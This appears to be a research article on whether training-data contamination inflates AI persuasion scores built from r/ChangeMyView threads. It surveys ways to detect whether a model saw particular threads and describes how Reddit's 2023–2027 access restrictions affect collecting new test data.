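With five replies, copying the winning one scores 90%, or 80% if ties count as zero. These scores assume that raters always prefer the winner to each losing reply. But raters are not the OP, and if they prefer the winner only 70% of the time, the score is much lower.

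| Human replies to the post (k) | Copying model's score if raters always prefer the winner | If they prefer it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 66% |
| 10 | 95% | 68% |

Real threads can be longer than this. Threads in Park and colleagues' test set average 38 comments, of which 2.5 are winners. If raters always sided with the OP, a model that only copied the winning human-written comments from such threads would score about 97%, close to the threshold for what OpenAI would call superhuman.

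OpenAI's baseline therefore matters, but the o3-mini system card doesn't make clear what it was. In the card's list of steps, OpenAI collects "existing persuasive human responses" as the baseline. A few lines later, the definition of the percentile refers to "a randomly selected human response". Ars Technica followed the second description, calling the comparison group random humans, and its headline compares the models with Reddit users at large.

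The two phrases are most naturally read together as meaning that OpenAI drew at random from a pool of persuasive replies. This reading fits less well with OpenAI's summary, which describes o3-mini's arguments as "similarly persuasive" to human writing on the same topics and adds that the model doesn't outperform top human writers. If the baseline held only replies that had earned a delta, o3-mini beat successful persuaders at least four times in five, and "similarly" would be an odd word for that. OpenAI also doesn't state that "persuasive" means a reply earned a delta. It could have selected replies by votes or by its staff's judgment.

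Under the first reading, word-for-word copying would give a score of about 50%, so copying alone can't explain the published score of 80 to 90. Under the second, copying alone could produce that score if raters' judgments closely match the deltas.

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers in the United States a winning reply and a GPT-3.5-turbo reply to each of 100 posts. Three people judged each pair and chose the reply more likely to change the OP's view. The majority chose the model's reply in 83 pairs, and the raters agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, where 1 is full agreement). If the model had copied the winning replies, the majority would have chosen its reply in about 50 pairs, and chance variation can't explain a difference that large.

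The generated texts don't resemble winning replies either. Nearly all of them express trust in the OP, often with a phrase like the one in the paper's title, but trust is the second-rarest of the nine social signals among winning replies. Knowledge was the signal most strongly associated with a delta, but across the three models, the odds that a reply conveyed it were 47% lower than for the human winners.

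It is less certain that the 83% measures persuasion, because the raters were guessing at a stranger's reaction. Dönmez and Falenska did not control for length or topic, and their raters agreed with the model's reply more often (92 of 100) than with the human one (66). The definition of a winning reply may also have put the human replies at a disadvantage. When an OP awarded a delta after a long exchange, Dönmez and Falenska counted every comment the successful challenger had made in it as a winning reply. A comment from the middle of such an exchange could easily seem weak when shown with only the original post.

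This result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. The 2022 version of ChatGPT, a close relative of GPT-3.5-turbo, reached only the 38th percentile in OpenAI's test. If OpenAI had used random replies, which should be easier to beat, its score should have been above 83. The low figure is some evidence that OpenAI's baseline was strong, but the tests also differed in many other ways. OpenAI's raters graded one reply at a time against a rubric, and the model versions and prompts weren't the same. Such differences in procedure seem able to move a score by 45 points. Partial copying would have a much smaller effect. If a model scores 70% with its own arguments and copies the winner in a fifth of threads, its score against a random one of five replies rises to 74%, assuming perfect raters. Against winning replies it falls to 66%, because the copies do worse than the model's own arguments would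 have.

These calculations don't cover a model that remembers the argument and rewrites it in its own words. In the car-horn thread, such a model would explain, politely and at length, that drivers already apologize with their hazard lights. Raters might well prefer this to the short human original, in which case the model would score above 50% even against winning replies. OpenAI describes the test as devising "an effective rebuttal or novel argument", but raters see only a post and a single reply, so they can't tell whether the argument is new. A high score against winning replies therefore rules out copied text, but the model may still have reused ideas from the thread.

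### Skill learned from similar arguments

A model may also score higher without having memorized any test thread. Views on taxes or capital punishment come up repeatedly, so a model trained on years of the forum has been exposed to the usual objections many times. If one of those discussions makes the same argument as a test thread in different words, the test is softly contaminated. For example, Dolma can include long delta messages that restate the winning argument.

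The most thorough measurement of this effect, in puzzles and programming, comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. The search covered all of the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard decontamination filters, which mostly look for matching strings, together removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones. A developer that searched its training data for the exact text of ChangeMyView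 test items could also miss most restatements of their arguments.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect scores. They split each benchmark in half, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 further on copies or rewordings of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves.

| Benchmark | Extra training on | Gain on the half it trained on | Gain on the other half |
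|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories) | copies or rewordings | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP | copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | rewordings | 2 points | 7 points |

The last column matters most here because the model improved on items for which it had seen no duplicate. Training on texts that were only close in topic to MuSR items barely changed its accuracy, so general familiarity with the subject doesn't explain the gain. Even when rewordings made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, scores on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. That rate presumably comes from the other benchmarks, because the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in their search.

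Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow. This part of the evidence is weaker. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would score about 24%, so a real but modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

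These gains shouldn't be assumed to be the same size for persuasion, for several reasons. A logic puzzle has one right answer, and learning the method is enough to solve others of the same kind, but whether an argument earns a delta depends on the person reading it. The hazard-light argument would have been useless against an OP who already knew the custom. The fine-tuned models also learned from worked solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gained more when the teacher was better, so some of the improvement is due to the teaching. They were tested immediately after this training, whereas a scraped thread is usually one document among trillions of tokens, and its effect can fade during the extensive training that follows.

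The published scores limit how much prior exposure could have helped with delta prediction, since the best model reached a kappa of only 0.178 despite whatever it had learned from years of similar threads about which arguments win. Exposure could matter more in writing tests, because raters judge the text and not its effect on one particular OP. A stock argument that reads well will do well on every thread where it fits, and the forum is repetitive enough that a model has many chances to learn it. None of the studies here measures how much this raises scores. One could find out by training two copies of an open model, one with the forum's threads and one without, and having people rate what each writes.

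Whether a gain from training on old threads counts as inflation depends on what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show that a model can write convincing replies to new posts on r/ChangeMyView, skill learned from old posts is real ability, just as it is for a person who argues better there after reading the forum for ten years. The skill also counts as real in a safety assessment to the extent that the same arguments would work on the same views elsewhere, since an operator who wants to shift public opinion on immigration, for example, doesn't need original arguments.

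The score is misleading if read as a measure of persuasion in general. The forum's users have asked to hear the other side, write at length and follow rules of courtesy, so a style tuned to them may do little to persuade readers who never asked. Checking this requires a second persuasion test with human participants in a setting unlike the forum. OpenAI ran three other persuasion tests on o3-mini, but none can settle this. In one, people chose between political messages written by different models, with no human-written messages for comparison. The other two were games in which the model tried to extract money or a code word from GPT-4o.

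## Testing whether a model has seen particular threads

Low prediction scores put an upper limit on how much a model can have recalled, but they don't show whether a particular thread was in its training data. The tests researchers can use for that depend first on their access to the model and its training data. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, distinguish tests that use the training data or the model's internals, tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to words, and tests that need only its answers. Researchers can run all of these on OLMo-1B, whose training data is public. With a closed model such as o3-mini, outsiders can see little more than its answers.

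The tests appear roughly in order of how directly they show exposure. The ordering test comes last because it can detect only a copy of a dataset file, although its false-positive rate is the easiest to control.

### Searching a published corpus

If the developer has published the training data, a tester can check for a thread by searching the data for an exact phrase from one of its replies. Infini-gram can count the matches in corpora of trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer written by an OLMo model and finds the passages in it that occur word for word in the training data. It suits a writing test, where the tester wants to know whether a long stretch of the model's argument comes from an old reply.

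The results of a corpus search depend on the length of the search string. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the training corpus of OLMo 2 for a run of words from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The corpus contained the 15-word run for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to supply one, and the 25-word run for 77 of 219. Matches on 25 words are very unlikely to be accidental, but short stock phrases match often. For example, "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in that corpus.

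For a ChangeMyView reply, the 25 words should be the challenger's own. Challengers often quote the post before answering it, and a match on a quoted line would show only that the corpus contains the post. Reddit's formatting marks can also prevent an exact match, so searching for two or three such passages from each reply is worthwhile.

A match proves that the text was in the corpus. If the surrounding document includes the OP's delta message, the model could also have learned the outcome. If the document contains only the reply, as in Dolma, the tester has to search for the delta message separately.

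Exact search misses reworded text. Cheng and colleagues describe comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of what texts mean, as a partial remedy, but someone then has to judge the candidate matches. A search also covers only the indexed corpus. Anand wanted to study Olmo 3, but its training data is public and not indexed, so Anand had to use OLMo 2's corpus as a substitute.

### Completing a winning reply

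A completion test requires only sending text to the model and reading its output. The tester supplies the post and the opening of the winning reply, then compares the model's continuation with the rest of the real reply. Ideally, the tester sends the text without the formatting that marks a chat message. Many commercial models don't allow this, so the tester has to ask for the continuation in an instruction, which the model may refuse or answer with a paraphrase.

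The main risk is a false alarm, because a model can guess some endings without having seen them. Anand measured this on seven open models by giving each one the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a mathematics problem. One scoring rule flagged a problem only if the model's continuation matched the rest exactly. The other flagged it if the continuation scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The controls were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

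With 40% or 60% of the problem supplied, exact match flagged none of the controls. With 80% supplied, it flagged 8.6% of them, because AIME problems typically end in a short request such as "Find m+n" and little else was left to complete. ROUGE-L was less reliable, flagging 2.1% of controls at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. On MATH-500, the flag rate also depended heavily on the number of words left. With 60% of the problem supplied, ROUGE-L flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25.

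Anand therefore recommends supplying no more than 60% of the text, leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, preferring exact match, and running the test on recent texts of the same style. A further check is to give the same items to models from other families and count a flag only if those models mostly fail to produce the ending. This cut the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4% of problems and left the five models outside its family below 2%.

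ChangeMyView replies suit these rules fairly well. The opening replies in Tan and colleagues' pairs have at least 50 words, so a 60% cut leaves at least 20. An argument in ordinary prose should also be harder to guess than the end of a mathematics problem. A tester should remove replies that end by quoting the post, which the model has just read, or a famous text such as a constitutional amendment, because those endings are easier to guess.

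A verbatim continuation of 20 or more ordinary words is strong evidence that the model has stored the wording. It doesn't show whether the text came from Reddit, a crawl or a dataset file, or whether the model has any record of the delta. It also doesn't prove that the training data contained a copy of the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) challenges definitions of membership based on shared runs of words, since a model can complete a text that doesn't count as a member under such a definition.

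A failure to complete the reply is much weaker evidence about whether the model has seen the thread. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly from the first 60%. Anand tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, and got exact completions for 2.6%. The later training may have removed the ability to recite the problems without removing the benefit of having seen them, though Anand does not call this proven.

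Translation can also hide exposure. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), models trained on translated test questions reproduced the original wording less often than a clean model did. In the car-horn thread, a model could similarly have learned the hazard-light argument from a restatement yet be unable to reproduce any sentence of the reply.

Anand's results for Olmo 3 show that a model's ability to complete a text can be a weak indicator of whether it has seen that text. ROUGE-L flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose text appeared in a large collection of web pages used for OLMo 2, and 16 of the 163 whose text the search did not find anywhere. The comparison is imperfect because it uses the older model's corpus, but most of those 16 flags probably resulted from good guesses.

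### Picking the original from paraphrases

Recognizing a text is usually easier than reciting it, and a tester can check for recognition even in a model available only through a chat window. The tester has another model write three paraphrases of the winning reply, then shows the tested model all four versions and asks which one appeared on the forum. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the original should appear equally often in each of the four positions.

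When a model tries to pick the original reply from four options, its baseline should be its accuracy on replies written after its training cutoff, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. A model can beat 25% without having seen a thread, because paraphrases written by a language model have a recognizable style, and a reply with a typing error and an abrupt ending is probably the human one. Suppose a model picks the original for 110 of 200 old replies, or 55%, and for 40% of replies written after the cutoff. Only the 15-point difference is a sign of exposure. With a 25% baseline, the 40% result would also look like exposure, even though those replies were written too late to be in the training data.

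Since all four options make the same argument, a positive result shows that the model is familiar with the wording, but not that it knows whether the comment received a delta. The test also fails if the paraphrases change the meaning, because the model can then choose the option that best answers the post.

A related method hides part of an item and has the model fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models this way on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When the researchers hid an answer option, DeepSeek-R1 partially matched it 76.6% of the time, against a random baseline of 5%, yet it never recovered a hidden word exactly. The researchers interpret this as a diffuse form of memory. But a model that understands the question can often roughly guess the missing option, so the random baseline is too low, as is the 25% baseline for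 the paraphrases.

The same study reworded the questions to see whether accuracy fell. When the wording became indirect, accuracy in law and ethics fell by an average of 20 points. A tester could do the same with a delta prediction test by paraphrasing both replies. However, a fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the OP may have been persuaded by the phrasing that the paraphrase removed.

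### Membership inference from token probabilities

Membership inference uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) defines it as computing a score for a text and classifying the text as training data if the score reaches a threshold. The tester needs either the model's weights or an interface that returns the probability of each token in a supplied text.

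The simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens, since a model should find a text more predictable if it has trained on it. Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024), averages only over the least predictable ones:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/|M|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in M

Here x is the text, M is the set containing the K% of its tokens with the lowest probability given the preceding tokens, and |M| is the size of that set. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. The reasoning is that a text the model hasn't seen nearly always contains a few words with very low probability, and training on the text raises the probability of even those words.

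For a ten-token sentence and K = 20, M contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.002, the natural logarithms are −4.61 and −6.21 and the score is −5.41. If training on the sentence had raised the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.05, the score would be −2.30.

Words can also be predictable for many reasons other than the model having trained on the thread. If a test compared r/ChangeMyView replies from 2014 with replies from after the training cutoff, Min-K% Prob would separate the two groups even if the model had never trained on the forum. The recent replies discuss events and products that postdate its training data, and the names of these will be among the least predictable tokens. Many published evaluations have this flaw, and on several of them, simple classifiers that did not use the language model at all did better than the membership tests.

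Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed the flaw by randomizing which documents the model was trained on. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, about 50 billion tokens, with the chosen documents inserted. The Allen Institute's own version of the model had trained on the same data in the same order without those documents, so it served as the control.

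For the 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model and were used in training only once, scores that used the trained model alone had an AUC within 0.07 of chance. These documents were scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The StackExchange posts were the closest in the study to Reddit threads.

Comparing each document's probability under the two models raised the AUC to 0.767. However, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, this method identified only 3.8% of the seen ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source raised that share to 31.4%. These results relied on a perfect comparison model, which nobody has outside an experiment.

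At the same 1% false-positive rate, the test began to catch most documents once they had been inserted into the training data somewhere between four and eight times. A famous thread with many copies online is therefore much easier to detect than an ordinary one.

The experiment also shows why a high probability for forum text is weak evidence that a model was trained on that text. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became more predictable by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their matched partners. Training on some ChangeMyView threads could likewise make all ChangeMyView threads more predictable to a model, including ones it had never seen.

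Testing a collection of threads is far more promising than testing one thread. With the perfect comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents had been in training. Reaching the same chance took 14 pairs with a model that the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with a version of OLMo 2 from before the final training stage.

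To test whether a model has seen particular r/ChangeMyView threads, an outsider needs old replies that the model did not see. A thread's winning and losing replies can't be used for this comparison, because both were public. Dolma's three-vote minimum for comments may provide a suitable comparison, since replies with three votes were eligible for OLMo-1B's training data and replies with two were not. The two groups come from the same years and should differ very little if the tester uses the vote counts in the Pushshift files, compares replies of similar length, and checks that the two-vote replies don't appear elsewhere in Dolma.

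### The published order of a dataset

The ordering test comes from Oren and colleagues' *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). It relies on the fact that a dataset file lists its items in some order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. The tester computes the probability of the items in the published order, shuffles them many times, and computes it again after each shuffle. With 99 shuffles, the p-value is

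p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / 100

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of the 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. A model that had not seen the items would produce this result only once in a hundred tests, however predictable the items are. The paper points out that completion tests have no comparable guarantee and detect only memorization strong enough to appear in the model's output.

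Like membership inference, the test needs token probabilities. Researchers could run it on Tan and colleagues' pair file, the pair file in Webis-CMV-20, or the r/ChangeMyView part of the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset. A positive result would show that the model had trained on the file, including its labels.

The test requires the published order to be arbitrary. If a file lists threads by date, or keeps several pairs from one post together, a model may assign the published order a higher probability without having seen it. The tester would need to keep the pairs from each post together when shuffling and leave out files sorted by date.

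A negative result does not rule out that the model saw the threads through another source. Threads downloaded from Pushshift or crawled from Reddit come in a different order from the dataset file, so a model could have trained on every thread in the Tan corpus and still test negative. It could also test negative after training on the file itself if the developer had split the file into separate items and shuffled them, as developers commonly do with training documents.

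### Later training can hide exposure

Most of these tests look for memorized wording, which can be harder to find in reasoning models because of their further training. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models to test ten detection methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, along with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than that of a model trained on clean data.

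At that point, Min-K% Prob and two similar scores could partly distinguish the questions the model had seen from those it had not, with an average AUC of 0.73. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on questions from outside the benchmarks. The AUC fell to 0.58, and longer training brought it close to chance. Much of the inflation in the model's benchmark scores remained, however, with an average of 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same kind of training.

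When Wang and colleagues gave the contaminated model more supervised training on clean data instead of GRPO, the exposure stayed detectable, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain why it becomes harder to detect after GRPO. They traced the effect to clipping, a rule within GRPO that limits how far a single update can move the model. The AUC of the simplest score fell by 14 points on a scale of 100 with clipping, compared with about 2 without it. Many reinforcement-learning methods use clipping, so the problem probably extends beyond GRPO.

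Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues trained four finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions, which raised one model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62 across the four models. The test depends on a model being more confident on questions it has seen than on ones it hasn't, but training had also made these models more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so the difference was small.

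Later training doesn't always erase the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the Allen Institute's full post-training, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average difference between inserted and held-out documents remained. They measured the probability of the documents themselves and had a comparison model with identical later training. Wang and colleagues instead scored answers that the models generated, because a tester normally can't see the worked solutions used in training.

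Old ChangeMyView threads would most likely have entered a model as ordinary pretraining text, which is closer to the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. But outsiders have neither the token probabilities nor a comparison model for OpenAI's o-series, so they can't use the method that worked. If o3-mini failed to reproduce the threads in a completion test, that would be weak evidence that it had not seen them.

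### The one direct test on ChangeMyView

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* appears to contain the only published recall test on ChangeMyView. It tests recall of outcomes using two prompts, only one of which names r/ChangeMyView. GPT-5.4 mini was right 53.6% of the time with either prompt, and the measured difference was −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to +2.3).

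The researchers conclude that the model shows no sign of recalling outcomes. The lack of a difference between the two prompts is only moderate evidence for this, because the exchange itself should be a much better cue than the forum's name, and a firmly memorized outcome would have helped under both prompts. The low accuracy is stronger evidence. If the model guessed whenever it didn't remember, an accuracy of 53.6% means it recalled about 7% of the outcomes, and the top of the confidence interval corresponds to about 12%.

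The errors support the same conclusion. Without the forum's name, the model correctly classified 69.4% of the replies that had failed and 37.9% of those that had won, which suggests a general tendency to predict that nobody changes their mind. Naming the forum made the model somewhat more likely to predict a delta but no more accurate. In a separate comparison of 800 pairs, it chose the winning reply 56.9% of the time, slightly less often than a classifier that used only word count (59.3%).

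This leaves open whether GPT-5.4 mini could recite the replies or recognize them among paraphrases. No completion, paraphrase, membership or ordering test seems to have been published for ChangeMyView threads or for text from other Reddit forums, though the search for tests on other forums was less thorough.

### A worked protocol with 600 replies

The following design tests separately whether a model recalls the replies and whether it recalls their outcomes. All the results are invented. The tester takes 200 threads from an old corpus and selects one winning and one losing reply from each, both at least 50 words long and similar in length. As controls, the tester selects one winning and one losing reply from each of 100 threads that began after the model's training cutoff, with similar topics and lengths. A language model may have written some of these recent replies, which could make them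 easier to continue. That would raise the number of false alarms among the controls and make the test more conservative.

1. Give the model each post and the first 60% of the reply. Flag the reply if the model reproduces the next 20 words exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A fixed number of words stops short endings from inflating the count.
2. Run the same items on models from other families, and drop any flag where most of those models also succeed.
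3. Compare the old winning replies with the new replies, then the old losing replies with the new ones. Use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of so uneven a split by chance, and require a one-sided p below 0.01. If no new reply has a flag, seven flags among 200 old replies are enough. If one new reply has a flag, it takes nine.
4. Show the model both replies from each thread, in random order, and ask which one won the delta. Compare its accuracy on the 200 old pairs with its accuracy on the 100 new pairs.

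If the model picks the winner in 57% of new pairs, it has to pick the winner in about 71% of old pairs for the difference to pass the same 1% threshold. The table gives six possible results.

| Flags, old winners (of 200) | Flags, old losers (of 200) | Flags, new replies (of 200) | Winner picked, old pairs | Winner picked, new pairs | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 58% | 57% | No evidence of recall, though the threads may still have been in the training data |
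| 24 | 22 | 1 | 59% | 57% | Recalls replies, with no sign of knowing who won |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 60% | 57% | Recalls winning replies more often, with no sign of using this to pick them |
| 24 | 22 | 1 | 78% | 57% | Recalls both replies and outcomes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 78% | 57% | May recall outcomes without the wording, but other explanations come first |
| 24 | 22 | 20 | 58% | 57% | The flags don't measure recall, or the stated cutoff is wrong |

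The second row shows the pattern expected from a model trained on separate comments, without the deltas. A prediction test on these threads could still be valid for that model, but a writing test would be less reliable because the model could reuse arguments it has memorized.

The difference between winners and losers in the third row is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned the labels. A length filter like Dolma's, or other people quoting the winning replies, could also have made those replies more common in the training data. The fourth step checks whether the model uses its familiarity with those replies to pick winners.

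Two other explanations for the fifth row need to be ruled out before anyone concludes that the model remembers outcomes. The old posts may still contain an edit announcing the delta, or the winners may be longer than the losers in the old pairs but not in the new ones. If neither is true, recall of the outcomes becomes the more likely explanation.

The protocol is much more sensitive to recited replies than to recalled outcomes. A model that could recite 5% of the old winning replies would produce at least seven flags almost 90% of the time. In the outcome comparison, if the model recalls a share of the old outcomes and otherwise does as well as on new pairs, the step from 57% to 71% corresponds to recalling about a third of them. An 80% chance of detecting recall of one outcome in ten would require about 2,600 old pairs and as many new ones. The Tan corpus has enough old pairs, but the new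 ones would have to come from Reddit.

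## Obtaining threads since Reddit restricted access in 2023

A tester needs about 2,600 pairs of replies from threads newer than the model to detect weak recall of outcomes. Before 2023, a student who could write a short program might have collected them in a few days. As of December 2026, anyone can still read r/ChangeMyView in a browser, but Reddit has closed, or plans to close by March 2027, most of the ways outsiders could copy its threads in bulk with its consent.

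### Before 2023

Programs normally get Reddit posts and comments through the company's API (application programming interface), which was free until 2023. It worked well for retrieving threads whose identifiers were already known, but poorly for finding old ones, because a list of a forum's posts stops after about 1,000 entries. On a busy forum, those entries cover only a few weeks.

Pushshift filled this gap by copying nearly everything. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes monthly files with 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019, along with Pushshift's own API. A benchmark builder could download the files, keep the records from r/ChangeMyView, link the comments to their posts, and find the deltas through DeltaBot's confirmations. Facebook and Twitter had changed their data access rules by then, but the paper lists Reddit among the sites that still offered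 open APIs and data files.

Pushshift's files can also differ from what Reddit returns today. Pushshift generally copied text soon after its author posted it, so the files can include comments that authors or moderators later deleted. An early copy is also less likely to contain an edit that reveals the outcome. However, the builder may be storing words that people chose to withdraw.

### The changes of 2023

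On 18 April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for access to its API. SiliconANGLE's *Reddit to charge for access to its API* (2023) presents this as a response to AI companies that had been collecting the data for free. The next day, in *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data*, Gordon (2023) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had said researchers would keep free access. New terms for developers took effect on 19 June and a new data policy on 1 July, according to Nordic APIs' *Everything You Need To Know About the Reddit API Changes*. Charges for heavily used apps also began on 1 July.

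Reddit cut off Pushshift's access at the start of May 2023, before any of these changes took effect, for breaking the API terms. It restored access that summer, but only for moderators it approves and only for moderation work. Researchers could still use the official API for free, but they lost the service they had used to find out which old threads existed.

Accounts differ on what the 2023 terms let researchers do with the data. The Decoder's *Reddit ends its role as a free AI training data goldmine* reports that Reddit allowed AI training only with its express permission and did not generally restrict scientific use. A University of Bath summary of a paper by Davidson and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* says that Reddit now prohibits using its users' data for machine learning.

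A writing test doesn't involve training a model, but a prediction study often fits a classifier to the threads, which is machine learning under any interpretation of the term. Anyone who plans to fit or fine-tune a model should ask Reddit for permission that explicitly covers that use.

### Crawler rules and API approval, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 Reddit published a Public Content Policy that requires commercial users to have a contract. It also opened a forum for academics, which became the home of its researcher programme. University researchers apply to the programme, and Reddit decides what to give them. In June 2024 Reddit announced that it would block or slow down unknown crawlers, but said that good-faith users, including researchers and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, would keep their access.

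The exception for the Internet Archive lasted about a year. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Archive to saving Reddit's home page, after finding that AI companies had been taking Reddit content from the Archive's copies. Benchmark builders can no longer rely on the Archive for dated copies of new ChangeMyView threads.

Getting an API key also became harder. Until November 2025, developers could get one immediately by filling in a form on Reddit's site. Reddit then replaced this system with an approval process under a "Responsible Builder Policy", according to Molehill, a blog that earns money from affiliate links.

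### The closure now under way

Reddit restricted the API further in August 2026, when it told third-party apps to move to its Developer Platform, also called Devvit, which runs apps inside Reddit. According to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, a Reddit administrator wrote that month that the company would "continue to support limited public API access", and that the change "honestly won't happen this year". On 30 September Reddit published a schedule that ends public access altogether:

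- On 31 October 2026, it stops accepting new requests for public API access.
- On 13 November 2026, it ends RSS feeds, which let software check a forum for new posts without logging in.
- On 12 January 2027, it begins removing access from apps and users that have not registered or responded to its outreach.
- In March 2027, it closes public access for everyone who still has it.

A research group that had no key by the end of October can no longer apply for one. A group with a key can use it for a few more months if it registers in time. According to Clubic's *Reddit ferme le robinet du RSS*, it is unclear what happens to registered apps after March, but Reddit's changelog of 8 October, reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), gives March as the end of all remaining public access.

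Only partners with written agreements are exempt. Rijo lists academic researchers among the groups that must either move to Devvit or hold a paid agreement. Devvit was built for moderation tools and community apps, and a forum's moderators normally decide which apps to install. Collecting threads through Devvit would probably require the cooperation of r/ChangeMyView's moderators and Reddit's permission to take the text off the platform. Anyone relying on the researcher programme would be safer getting written confirmation that access continues after March 2027.

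### The routes compared

In December 2026, a benchmark builder can obtain threads through the routes below. The last column is a judgment about what a typical ethics board or journal would accept, since their rules vary.

| Route | Threads it covers | Reddit's permission | Likely gaps | Ethics board or journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official API, with an existing key | Any thread still online, if its identifier is known | Yes, for the approved use, until early 2027 | Deleted text, and no full list of old threads | Easy to justify |
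| Reddit's researcher programme | Whatever Reddit grants | Yes | Probably deleted text | Easiest to justify |
| Pushshift files shared by torrent | Up to December 2022 in one common version | No | Later edits and votes | Often accepted, if the builder has a plan for deleted text |
| Arctic Shift | From Reddit's early years into the period after 2023 | No known agreement | Possible gaps in recent months | Harder to justify for new threads |
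| Scraping Reddit's pages | Whatever the pages show | No | Folded branches and blocked requests | Hard to justify |
| A commercial data service | Often recent months only | Through the service's contract | Possibly the links between replies | Depends on the contract |

Torrents share large files among many computers, so no single host can withdraw them. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) used a Reddit collection shared this way. The collection's first version holds the 20,000 largest forums from June 2006 to December 2022, and a later one holds 40,000. r/ChangeMyView is large enough that it should be in both. The paper describes the Pushshift dataset as a result of the 2023 restrictions, but Pushshift had already been releasing its files for years.

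Arctic Shift is a volunteer project that continued collecting after Reddit cut Pushshift off. It offers downloads and a search tool that can list a forum's threads by date. This makes it the most practical source of threads newer than a model's training cutoff, but also the source whose standing with Reddit is least certain. If it depends on the public API, it may not be able to add new threads after March 2027. A builder who needs its recent threads should download them now and record the date and version.

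Scraping means running a program that opens Reddit's pages and copies the text. Reddit's terms forbid this without permission. Old Reddit, an earlier version of the site, has simple pages that are easy to copy, but Clubic reports that Reddit will soon limit it to logged-in moderators and to logged-in users who have visited it in the past 90 days. Scraping Old Reddit would then require an account, which Reddit could close.

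Some commercial services have agreements that cover Reddit data, but these have narrowed too. Brandwatch (2026), which sells tools for tracking public opinion online, has limited its historical Reddit data to 13 months as of 28 August 2026, so the data goes back only to about the end of July 2025. That could be enough for a test of new threads. Subscribers can export whatever text is visible in the service, but before paying, the builder would have to check that the export shows which comment each reply answers, because a delta can't be assigned to a reply without that link.

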